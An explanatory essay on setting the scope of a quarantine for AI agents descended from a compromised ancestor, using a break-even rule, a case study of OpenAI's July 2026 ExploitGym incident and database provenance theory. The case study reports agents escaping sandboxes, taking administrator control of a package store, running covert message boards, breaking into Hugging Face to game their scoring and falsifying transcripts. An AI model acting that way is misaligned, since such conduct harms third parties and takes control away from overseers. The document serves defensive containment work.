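# How widely to quarantine AI agents descended from a compromised ancestor

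## What agents inherit and what a quarantine must decide

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop, with tools, memory and permission to act. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step (for example, by sending an email or running a command), and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a plain prompt or scripted workflow. Agents increasingly work in groups, where one agent splits a job into parts and starts other agents, called subagents, to do them, often without a person approving each start. A large job can leave behind many related agents, files and stored notes that nobody planned in detail.

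A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, as text. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as though its user had written them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from four other countries, gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker needs no access to the conversation between agent and user. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the instructions can be in any web page, document or database record the agent eventually reads. The survey cites benchmark tests in which such attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against then-leading models.

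An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, because its memory holds a false belief or because training has distorted its behaviour. Whatever the cause, the compromised ancestor is the agent, run or model where the corruption first enters. Finding and stopping it may be easier than dealing with what it has passed on, since by then it may have started other agents, written notes that others have read, or supplied text from which a new model learned. Anything that inherits from the ancestor in one of these ways is a descendant, and its generation is the number of inheritance steps between it and the ancestor.

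The operator then has to decide which descendants to quarantine. Quarantining an agent means stopping it, or removing its ability to act and pass on output, until the operator knows what state it is in. A quarantine's scope is the set of descendants it covers. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) write in *Airlock* that stopping only the faulty agent misses the agents that have already read its output, while halting the whole workflow destroys healthy work.

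### Four routes of inheritance

The most direct route is spawning, when one agent starts another. Suppose an office assistant reads a poisoned email at nine o'clock and starts a subagent at five past to draft a report. At ten past, the operator finds the planted text and deletes it from the assistant's memory, but the subagent still has it. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, demonstrated this weakness in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. In practice, OpenClaw gives a new subagent its parent's chat history and tool settings and lets it fall back on the parent's logins. The copy is made at spawning, so later corrections to the parent do not reach it. Stopping the parent may not help either. Reid and colleagues describe subagents that keep running, unseen, after their parent has stopped, and recommend a shutdown signal that passes from parent to subagent.

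Cai and colleagues count as descendants only the agents on an unbroken line from parent to child. This definition is too narrow for a quarantine, because contamination also spreads between agents with no common parent when one reads what another has written. Reid and colleagues describe a case in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four of its agents were organising an event, and one, running OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent, running Claude Sonnet, to look the list up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name in the shared file system, and every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. No attacker was involved, but an attacker's text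 could spread through a shared file in the same way.

Credentials, the keys and tokens agents use to log in to other systems, are a third route. If an invoicing agent and a refunds agent share a token for the company's payment system, an attacker who hijacks the invoicing agent can issue refunds or change the records the refunds agent relies on, without sending the refunds agent a message. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against sharing keys between agents for similar reasons, and notes that actions taken under a borrowed identity can evade audit controls. Revoking the token closes this route but also stops every other agent that depends on the token, including the clean ones.

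Training is the slowest route. A company might collect ten thousand support conversations written by its large model and train a small model to imitate them. If someone had corrupted the large model before it wrote them, the small model may learn the corruption too. Clearing the small model's memory would not remove what it learned, which would be stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets. More training may not remove it either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists experimental evidence that a model trained to write insecure code in response to a trigger can keep doing so after standard safety training.

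A real incident can involve more than one route. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents used a shared credential to build themselves a message board, and agents running a model trained while that board existed later built another.

### Exposed or contaminated

A descendant is exposed if contamination could have reached it from the ancestor by some path. It is contaminated if the compromise has actually changed its state or behaviour. The US health department, HHS, similarly reserves "isolation" for people who are sick and "quarantine" for people who were exposed and may or may not become sick. Operators of AI agents use both words for agents in either condition, which makes it easy to forget how many quarantined agents are there only because they were exposed.

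Far fewer agents may be contaminated than were exposed. Cai and colleagues prove that if every spawning copies the parent's full memory, one injection into the root agent reaches the memory of every descendant, but they present this as a worst case. A subagent that starts from a short, fixed prompt for a single task inherits the planted text only if the prompt contains it, so it can be clean even though its parent is compromised. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends making limited inheritance the norm by giving each subagent only the tools, data and contacts its task needs, rather than everything its parent could reach. Even an agent whose memory holds the planted text may never act on it.

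Exposure is also much easier to establish than contamination, which takes inspection or testing. An operator with a good lineage record, meaning stored evidence of which agent, memory or model came from which, can read exposure off the record, for instance by tracing a provenance graph from a source to everything derived from it. Automatic schemes therefore tend to set scope by exposure. *Recursive Governance* (2026) works through a network of 17 agents in which one fails, and the scheme blocks six others while the remaining ten continue. It blocks the six only because they are downstream of the failure, so all, some or none of them may be contaminated.

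An operator who acts before test results arrive can make two mistakes. One is a false quarantine, which isolates a descendant that is not contaminated and causes delay and lost work. The other is a missed descendant, a contaminated agent left running that can keep doing damage and contaminating others. With the same evidence, a wider quarantine produces fewer missed descendants but more false quarantines.

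Published operating guidance covers the flagged agent in more detail than its relatives. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* describes saving a snapshot of the flagged agent, revoking its credentials and broadcasting a warning so that workflows that depend on it can switch to a safe fallback. How far to extend the isolation is less settled. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists a formal definition of the "quarantine boundary", the set of agents to suspend pending review, as future work.

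### The break-even rule

A simple calculation gives a first answer. Let p be the chance that a particular descendant is contaminated, H the harm to expect if a contaminated agent runs on while the review takes place, and C the cost of isolating it for that time. Isolating costs C whether or not the agent turns out to be contaminated. Leaving it alone costs H with probability p, or pH on average. The operator should therefore isolate the descendant when

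pH > C, or equivalently when p > C/H.

This assumes that isolation prevents all of H, which is reasonable for an agent that has lost all power to act but less reasonable for one that has already leaked a password.

Forecasters know this rule as the cost-loss model, which *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) traces to work by Thompson in 1962. If the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain, people should take protection when it costs them less than 10% of the loss it would prevent. Medicine's version is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* defines the threshold as the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good.

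In a hypothetical system, each agent spawns five others. The transmission rate, the share of exposed agents that become contaminated, is 0.3 at each generation, so an agent in generation n is contaminated with probability 0.3^n. H is 100 and C is 1, in any shared unit, so the threshold C/H is 0.01.

| Generation | Agents | Chance that each is contaminated | Expected number contaminated | Cost of isolating all | Expected harm if all run on |
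|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 5 | 150 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.09 | 2.3 | 25 | 225 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.027 | 3.4 | 125 | 338 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.0081 | 5.1 | 625 | 506 |

Isolating each of the first three generations does less harm than it prevents, but isolating the fourth would do more. The operator therefore isolates the first three, 155 agents in all, about 7 of them contaminated.

About 148 of the 155 are then false quarantines, but the policy is still correct, because one contaminated agent does a hundred times the damage of one needless isolation, and a 2.7% chance of contamination is enough to justify a pause. Doctors reason in the same way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, since the disease kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. A high share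 of clean agents in quarantine is therefore not evidence, on its own, that the scope was too wide, since that also depends on C and H. Under the same rule, about 5 contaminated agents in the fourth generation keep running, because catching them would mean stopping 620 clean ones.

The scope of a quarantine is very sensitive to the transmission rate. At a rate of 0.9, the chance of contamination stays above 1 in 100 for 43 generations. With five children per agent, that would be more than 10<sup>30</sup> agents, so in practice the operator isolates every descendant. The harm, H, has a smaller effect on the number of generations. At a rate of 0.3, raising H tenfold to 1,000 adds only two generations. But the family branches so fast that these two generations greatly enlarge the quarantine, to 3,905 agents, of which about 20 are contaminated.

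Considering each descendant separately is the rule's greatest weakness. It leaves out onward spread, for one. In the illustration, a contaminated agent contaminates an average of 1.5 of its five children, so the compromise grows with each generation. Suppose the fourth generation has not yet spawned any agents. Leaving a contaminated member running risks 100 of harm from the agent itself and another 150 through its children. This raises H to 250, which is enough to put the fourth generation in quarantine. Counting just one further generation therefore expands the quarantine from 155 agents to 780.

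The cost of quarantining an agent also depends on what happens to other agents. Revoking a token shared by ten agents may cause little more disruption than stopping one, or ten times as much as expected, depending on what the other nine were doing. Pausing a parent leaves its children waiting for replies. Pausing one of six interchangeable translators causes little disruption unless the other five are already paused. Adding up C agent by agent ignores these interactions, so the total can be too high or too low.

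The operator also has to estimate p. An error in the estimate does no harm as long as the estimate and the true value fall on the same side of the threshold, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows for the decision whether to send a possibly faulty answer for review. When they fall on different sides, it may be worth gathering more information before deciding. *Decentralised, privacy-preserving Bayesian inference for mobile phone contact tracing* (2020) values a medical test by how much its result would lower the expected loss, including the benefit of isolating other people sooner. This approach suits agents descended from one ancestor well, because testing one agent also gives evidence about its relatives. If compromise spreads only through spawning and a reliable test clears one first-generation agent, its 5 children and 25 grandchildren are clean too, so the operator can release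 31 agents on one result. Testing all five first-generation agents would let the operator release more than 100 of the 155 descendants on average.

An operator who cannot rule out a high transmission rate has to isolate almost as many generations as one who is sure the rate is high. Suppose an operator thinks rates of 0.3 and 0.9 are equally likely. The chance of contamination at each generation is the average of the chances under the two rates, and it stays above 1 in 100 for 37 generations. After the first few generations, almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that the rate is 0.9. Averaging the two rates first, to get 0.6, would lead the operator to isolate only nine generations.

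## OpenAI in July 2026: from one evaluation to a family of models

The people at OpenAI who responded when its agents broke into another company in July 2026 had no estimate of a transmission rate. For several weeks, they also had not settled on what the compromised ancestor was. They treated the problem as a test run that could safely continue, then as a hacked server, then as a dangerous evaluation, and only at the end as a model related to others. They widened the quarantine each time their view changed, mostly because agents had done something worse in the meantime.

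The incident centred on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI uses it to measure how well its models can hack, so it turns off some safeguards and runs the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to have no internet access. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosts internally. Some began leaving one another notes in the store, and later used it to reach the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how ExploitGym would score them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses the name Internal Model 1 for the unreleased research model behind most of this activity.

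No attacker planted anything, so the damage can't be traced to a single injection. The best candidates for the ancestor are training runs from May and June, in which agents first learned to use the store this way, but nobody handling the early alerts was looking that far back.

### One run, then one server

On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, but they had not yet discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before. The agents kept that control until July 4, when their traffic crashed Artifactory.

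Stopping the run would not have removed the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, reports that those agents came from runs that OpenAI launched from July 7 onwards. The bigger loss was information about other agents. A team inside OpenAI had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. If the June responders had asked which other agents had used the board, they might have found the same behavior in training runs that were weeks older. Instead, the leaders who took charge on July 5 did not know about the board or why it mattered.

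OpenAI's July 5 response was sound for a hacked server. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt store online early on July 6 with the known weakness fixed. New workloads no longer received the shared login. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The quarantine had covered one service and one set of credentials, and the models whose agents had broken into the service could run again.

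### What the rebuild left behind

Rebuilding Artifactory also erased the message board, although OpenAI describes this as a side effect. Less than three days later, on July 8, agents running Internal Model 1 had found another way to leave messages in the new store. More than 50 agents were using what became the main board within a few hours of its first post.

OpenAI had trained Internal Model 1 while the first board existed. When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found rare cases of agents using improvised channels to work together and concluded that training had reinforced the behaviour. The more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model. If that account is right, the behaviour remained in the model's weights after the rebuild removed the messages.

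The account is plausible, but nobody has isolated the cause. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that founded the main board did not know about an earlier board. It had been able to write to the store for seven hours before it thought of using it to ask for help, and other agents had independently started a smaller board about five hours earlier. The July agents also faced the same pressures as those in May, since their tasks had no solution and a shared store was one of the few things they could reach. A model trained without any message board might have built one too. Testing this would require a second model trained the same way as Internal Model 1 but without the board, and OpenAI has not described such an experiment.

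For the July 7 decision, it matters less than it might seem whether the agents had learned the trick or were just likely to reinvent it, because in either case OpenAI was restarting the same models on the same tasks with a similar store. Clearing the store could help only if the store had caused the problem.

The next recurrence did come from the store. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but could not establish which. All eleven agents that their analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. OpenAI had accidentally come close to quarantining the coordinators. Activity fell steeply, and on July 13 Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

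But nobody at OpenAI knew yet what was in the store, so nobody cleaned it. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the earlier agents had invented. Then, on July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the store open to anyone, and used them to regain administrator control. OpenAI points out that the agents could use this material to make new credentials at any time, so they didn't need to keep a hidden program running. A responder who searched only for suspicious programs could therefore have missed the danger.

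The agents of July 19 descended from the earlier ones by the reading route, although the two groups ran different models and may never have been active at the same time. A quarantine that stops agents but leaves their files readable can therefore fail days later, if those files are read by an agent that was not running when the responders drew up their list.

### From the evaluation to the model's relatives

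The July 19 break-in set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face attack. About five and a half hours after the alert, responders began stopping ExploitGym runs, and by the end of July 20 they had blocked the evaluation from starting. They shut down six workloads created by agents, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts agents had made. At first they also blocked all outbound network access for workloads in the affected research environment, and later removed Artifactory from it.

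OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an even broader hold. Immediately after the incident, the company paused every frontier model run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, regardless of the run's ancestry or whether it had ever had contact with the message board. This scope is practical for an operator with poor lineage records, because it is much easier to list every run that has a code tool than every run that has read a particular note.

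OpenAI extended its response to related models only after this. By July 23, OpenAI staff had reported that every workload using the family of internal research models was shut down, and the company had locked the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model at issue and of derivative models. On July 29 it found another checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from the same family and shut it down.

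OpenAI describes the overlooked checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may explain why it took six more days to find. A search that starts from running workloads will find busy models first and may miss a copy that one researcher uses occasionally. OpenAI mentions no harm from this checkpoint. But if it was contaminated, it would have been a missed descendant, and anyone relying on the July 23 report would have thought the search was complete. OpenAI has since moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and begun changing the encryption keys. These steps matter because weights can be copied like any other file, and someone could run a forgotten copy without knowing its history.

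OpenAI appears to have stopped the derivative models based on descent alone. It has not said how many there were, how it identified them, or whether any had misbehaved, so we can't tell how many were false quarantines. The break-even rule probably supports the decision anyway. Internal Model 1 was a prototype that only a few staff used and that OpenAI never meant to release, so isolating it caused relatively little disruption, and the same may have been true of its derivatives. A contaminated derivative could have caused another break-in.

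### How many agents a quarantine would have had to cover

Wijk and colleagues offer the best evidence of how far the behaviour had spread among the agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

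Their findings have unusual limits. Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. Those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators are not confident that they would have caught it lying. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI could also redact the published findings, and the study period ended on July 13, before leftover material was reused.

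OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents starting on July 7. About 1,200 of them took part in the main board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators also looked at 533 agents that were active on the board at the time of the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began. More than 90% of these joined the attack.

A quarantine could have covered any of these groups. The table uses 20,000 as the total launched, the smallest number that "tens of thousands" could reasonably mean.

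| Scope | Agents isolated | Attackers isolated | Attackers missed | Attackers as a share of those isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent launched | 20,000 | 700 | 0 | 3.5% |
| Every agent on the main board | 1,200 | 700 | 0 | 58% |
| Agents on the board four hours before the attack | 533 | about 480 | about 220 | about 90% |

The narrowest scope would have failed, although it looks the most accurate. It leaves out about 220 attackers, because agents that arrived later did not need hours of exposure before joining the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that newcomers joined very quickly once it was under way.

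Stopping every agent would have isolated 19,300 that did not attack. Under the break-even rule, this would still have been justified if one attacking agent did more than about 29 times as much harm as the loss from stopping one agent. If OpenAI had launched 90,000 agents, the threshold would have been about 130 times. The case for stopping everything looks strong even at that threshold, because an intrusion into someone else's systems cannot be undone, whereas the tests could have been repeated, although some runs had lasted for days and would have taken time to redo.

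Isolating the 1,200 board users seems the obvious compromise, but it would have been harder than the table implies because responders would have had to know about the new board, which was in a different place from the old one. The count of zero missed attackers also partly reflects how the investigators searched. They obtained most of their transcripts by looking for agents that had contacted the main board, so they were unlikely to find an attacker that had never used it. They did find some agents communicating elsewhere, but they believe this was a small minority of the traffic.

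Even so, searching by exposure to the board worked far better than searching for signs of the attack. OpenAI had chosen the investigators' first 285 or so transcripts by looking for traces of the intrusion, such as mentions of the systems involved. When it later took about 300 messages clearly about attacking Hugging Face, it could trace only 25% of them to agents in that set. The search for contact with the board produced 1,196 transcripts, and the investigators estimate that the agents in the combined collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI made the first selection to help people understand the attack, not to set a quarantine, but a responder who had quarantined only those agents would have isolated at most about 285 of roughly 700 attackers.

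### The agents that used the board but did not attack

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack. If the quarantine had covered every agent that used the board, most of these 500 probably would not count as false quarantines.

One reason is that agents joined the attack at different times. Early on July 11, only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. After one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face worked, the share rose rapidly to more than 90%. A responder who released every agent that was not attacking that morning would have released hundreds that were about to start. Other agents that had used the board stopped running before there was an attack to join, so their not attacking Hugging Face is little evidence that they would not have joined.

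Many agents had also changed their behaviour well before the attack. By July 10 most messages on the board were about ways to trick the test's scoring, and agents were assigning one another work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. An agent that takes on work from an unauthorised message board is already contaminated, and it can supply tools to attackers without attacking anything itself.

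The clearest candidate for a false quarantine is an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it, though even this agent did not warn anyone. The investigators searched all the transcripts for attempts to alert a human and found between three and six agents that had considered it, but none did it. Leaving the refusing agent running would have done little harm, but its refusal was visible only in its private reasoning, so an operator would have needed to read that reasoning before releasing it.

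We also can't treat the 90% figure as the chance that contact with the board turns a healthy agent into an attacker, because the agents on the board were not a fair sample. Most had found it while looking for a way around a task they could not do. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack also ran the same model. An agent with a solvable task and different training might have read the same messages and ignored them.

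The messages did have some effect. OpenAI reports that one agent paused because its instructions did not cover breaking into Hugging Face, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. But when Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour. Shared motives may explain much of the 90%. Separating their effect from that of the messages requires controlled experiments on spread between agents.

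### What the quarantine cost and how it ended

The most visible disruption was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run of this kind was on hold for longer and restarted on August 28. On September 1 OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

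These delays cannot all be attributed to the quarantine. OpenAI was also reacting to evidence that Astra, its next model, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules, which requires stronger safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But *Path to Astra* says the pause came after the incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. Both causes evidently contributed, and OpenAI has not published figures for how much delay each caused.

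Locking the weights also prevented experiments that would help to decide which of Internal Model 1's relatives needed isolating. Wijk and colleagues could not run the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. They could read what its agents had done, but they could not test whether it behaved differently in a changed setting, such as one with solvable tasks or no message board. A quarantine that allows a few supervised experiments would make such tests possible but add some risk.

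OpenAI lifted the broad hold in stages. It restored a limited, more secure way of executing code fairly quickly, then decided for each workload whether it could resume. OpenAI's conditions for bringing a model back cover its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. ExploitGym stayed disabled, and even lower-risk cyber evaluations did not return automatically. Safety and alignment work had priority for moving to the new environments, which reduces the chance that a quarantine delays the research needed to lift it.

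Nearly all of these conditions concern a model's surroundings. A workload can resume once its sandbox and monitors could handle a misbehaving agent, and nobody has to show that the agent is clean. This makes sense for a fault that nobody can locate in the weights, but release from OpenAI's quarantine is therefore only weak evidence of whether a descendant was contaminated.

It also replaces a temporary burden with a permanent one. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. At that rate, ten weeks of monitoring use as much computing power as two weeks of the activity itself.

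OpenAI has also changed its default response to alerts. When monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On June 27, the default was to let the run continue unless someone found a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task, which would let responders decide within minutes how much to halt. It believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, though it built those monitors knowing what the agents had done.

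### Where OpenAI drew the line around Astra

The agents that reused the left-over material on July 19 ran a model from the same family as Astra. Internal Model 1, which drove the attack on Hugging Face, was a different model. OpenAI describes the July 19 model as distinct from Astra because it had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. On that basis, it maintains that Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training along with other work, but did not quarantine Astra as it did Internal Model 1. On September 1, it announced that it would soon release Astra.

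There is a reasonable argument for drawing the line there. OpenAI's own review found that cheating and serious unauthorised communication had increased during reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. If the fault arose at that stage, a related model that had different post-training might not share it. Quarantining every model with a common origin could also cover most of a company's models, since developers often build many models on the same base.

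However, at least three OpenAI models misbehaved in this environment: Internal Model 1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the July 19 model. OpenAI calls them distinct models, and their post-training probably differed. The more models misbehave in the same way despite such differences, the less reassuring Astra's different post-training is. It justifies testing Astra separately, but not assuming that Astra is clean.

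OpenAI ran a test using the hardest ExploitGym tasks, to which it added "honeypots", decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to access the decoys in 56% of the tests and that Astra never did. This is much stronger evidence than the family history because it measures behaviour directly, but it comes from a simulation. OpenAI's description of the test mentions no message board and no other agents urging the model on, both of which were central to what happened in July.

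Internal Model 1 may also have written text that a later model was trained on. Wijk and colleagues note that their inquiry did not cover this question. OpenAI plans to filter model-written training data more strictly and to test models that teach other models more, so it evidently takes the possibility seriously. It has not said whether any such data reached Astra. A rule based on involvement in the incident would miss a model that had inherited the fault this way.

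Press criticism has focused more on OpenAI's incentives. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* points to at least three escapes from test environments in three weeks and doubts that the company's restraint will last under commercial pressure. Anthropic's response to the pause shows that this pressure is real. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. A company that isolates its next flagship model loses time to competitors that do not, but it loses little by isolating a research prototype. OpenAI's line happens to fall between the two. The line may still be right, but where it falls is a reason to want the test results for Astra's relatives published, including the derivative models.

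GPT-5.6 Sol is in some ways the harder case. Its agents took part in the attack, and one of them ran code on a Hugging Face server, yet OpenAI kept selling the model throughout. OpenAI stresses that the agents in the incident ran with reduced safeguards. In its later tests, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions that customers get. So OpenAI isolated the derivatives of Internal Model 1 because of their ancestry, but left a known participant in service because of the safeguards around it. Leaving Sol in service depends on those safeguards being in place wherever it runs, and in July they were not in place on OpenAI's own research clusters.

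## Removing a bad source from a database

Database researchers have worked for decades on a better-defined version of the decision that OpenAI faced over Internal Model 1's derivatives. A database holds facts as records, and a query combines those records into new ones, which people may store and query again. When a source record proves false, someone has to decide which derived records to delete. Because a query is a fixed rule that anyone can read, researchers can often use theory to determine exactly which ones to delete, and many records derived from the false one turn out to be safe to keep.

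### Where, why and how

The provenance of a piece of data is an account of its sources and the steps that produced it from them. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished two kinds in *Why and Where*. Where-provenance is the place a query copied a value from. Why-provenance is the source data that had some influence on whether the value appears in the result. In *Provenance in Databases*, Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) compare both with how-provenance, which also describes how the sources combined, and illustrate all three with a small travel website.

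The website has a table of agencies and a table of tours. BayTours has one record in the agency table, with its phone number, and two in the tour table, for boat trips to Santa Cruz and Monterey. A query lists every agency that offers boat trips, with its phone number, so the list includes BayTours.

The query copies both the name and the number from the agency record, so that record is their where-provenance. This is useful for tracing a wrong phone number. But the query copies nothing from the boat trips. If both trips turn out to be fake, BayTours should come off the list, and someone who had traced only the copying would miss that entry, which is the equivalent of missing a descendant in a quarantine.

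The why-provenance of BayTours's place on the list consists of witnesses, which are sets of source records that are each enough to put it there. One witness is the agency record with the Santa Cruz trip, and the other is the agency record with the Monterey trip. If only the Santa Cruz trip is fake, BayTours stays on the list because the Monterey witness is intact. A fake agency record would invalidate both witnesses, so BayTours would be removed. A derived record has to be removed only when every one of its witnesses contains a false source record.

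### Sums and products

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) uses algebra to represent how-provenance, the record of how a query result was derived. Each source record gets a letter. Multiplication combines the letters of records that the query uses together, and addition combines alternative ways of deriving the same result. (A semiring is any system of values whose addition and multiplication follow the usual rules, though it may have no subtraction.) Setting a record's letter to 0 deletes that record.

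Suppose a company's database has three sources:

- a: an email in which a customer gives a postcode
- b: a table entry that puts this postcode in Leeds and in delivery zone 4
- c: a signed contract that gives the customer's city as Leeds

The company has derived two records from them. "The customer is in Leeds" follows from the email and the table entry together, or from the contract alone, so its provenance is a·b + c. "The customer is in delivery zone 4" needs the email and the table entry, so its provenance is a·b. Then the email turns out to be a forgery, and a becomes 0:

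- Leeds: 0·b + c = c, so the record stays
- Zone 4: 0·b = 0, so the record goes

A provenance graph has arrows running from each source to whatever came from it. Arrows lead from the email to both records, so following every arrow would remove both, and removing the Leeds record would be a false quarantine. An ordinary arrow shows that a source contributed to a result, but not whether the result needed it. Richer graphs can keep this information. *PUG* (2018), a provenance system, offers graphs detailed enough to recover the polynomials, as well as simplified ones that track only which outputs depended on which inputs. Airlock also uses a graph to set its quarantines, so their accuracy depends on what its arrows record.

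A complete list of ancestors has the same weakness. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, two derived records both descend only from the sources r and s, but the first has provenance 2r² + rs and the second has 2s² + rs. The first polynomial means that the query can produce the record in three ways, two of which use r twice and one of which uses r and s together. If s proves false, the first record is still supported by 2r², while the second's provenance becomes 0 and it has to be removed. The two records have identical lists of ancestors, so the lists can't show which one to remove.

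An operator who only wants to know what survives a deletion can use witnesses instead of the full polynomial. The polynomial's advantage is that other values can replace its letters. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) lists trust, cost and security clearance among the things that can be computed from the same stored expression.

Probability is the most useful of these for a quarantine, because a source is often only suspected of being bad. Suppose the email is genuine with probability 0.5, the table entry is right with probability 0.99 and the contract with probability 0.9, all independently. The zone 4 record has about a 50% chance of lacking sound support. The Leeds record lacks it only if both routes fail, which has a probability of (1 − 0.495) × (1 − 0.9), or about 5%. If isolating a record does a tenth as much harm as a false record would, then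 under the break-even rule we isolate the zone 4 record and leave the Leeds record alone.

Several suspect sources need to be checked together. *ProvSQL* (2025), a system that tracks provenance and probability, includes an example in which Paris appears in a result as long as the records of any two of three people are present. Someone who removed the suspect records one at a time, putting each back before removing the next, would find Paris in the result every time and miss that removing any two records together eliminates it.

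The alternative source also has to be independent. If an employee had filled in the contract from the forged email, c would depend on a, and the Leeds record would have to be removed too. Agents easily mistake a dependent source for an independent one, as those in the AI Village did when they took Sonnet's empty file as separate evidence of a contact list. Tracing every letter back to its original source exposes this mistake, provided that someone recorded where the file came from.

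Some derived records should be corrected rather than deleted when a source proves bad. In an example from Amsterdamer and colleagues, a department has three employees with salaries of 20, 10 and 15, and a derived record stores the total, 45. If the third employee's record proves false, the total should become 30. Storing a separate total for every possible set of deletions soon becomes impractical, because the number of totals can grow exponentially. Amsterdamer and colleagues instead keep each salary, tagged with its source, inside the expression for the total, so the database can recalculate it. One bad document can similarly distort an agent's summary of twenty documents without making it worthless, but nobody has a formula for subtracting one document from a summary.

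Storing provenance as a graph adds about 30% overhead in ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between databases, according to a slide by Tannen reproduced in Gatterbauer's *Principles of scalable data management*.

### What could have changed the result

Witnesses explain why a record is present, but a false source can also do harm by keeping a record out. Suppose a company makes its list of approved suppliers by removing blocklisted suppliers from its full list, and an attacker adds an honest supplier to the blocklist. No record on the approved list came from the false entry, so there is nothing on that list to delete, and someone has to restore the missing record.

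*Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) proposed a broader definition that covers such cases. Under dependency provenance, a part of the output depends on a part of the input if changing that input might change that output. In the paper's main example, a query averages the molecular weights of the proteins in each chemical reaction, and one average comes out negative. That average depends on the weights that went into it, including an obviously wrong −700, and on the ID numbers used to select the proteins. It does not depend on the proteins' names, so someone looking for the error can ignore them.

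A result also depends on the data used to choose its source. Cheney and colleagues give the example of a function that returns y if x is 0 and x + 1 otherwise. When x is 0, the result is a copy of y, but it also depends on x, because a different x could have changed it. When x is 5, the result is 6 whatever y is, so it depends only on x.
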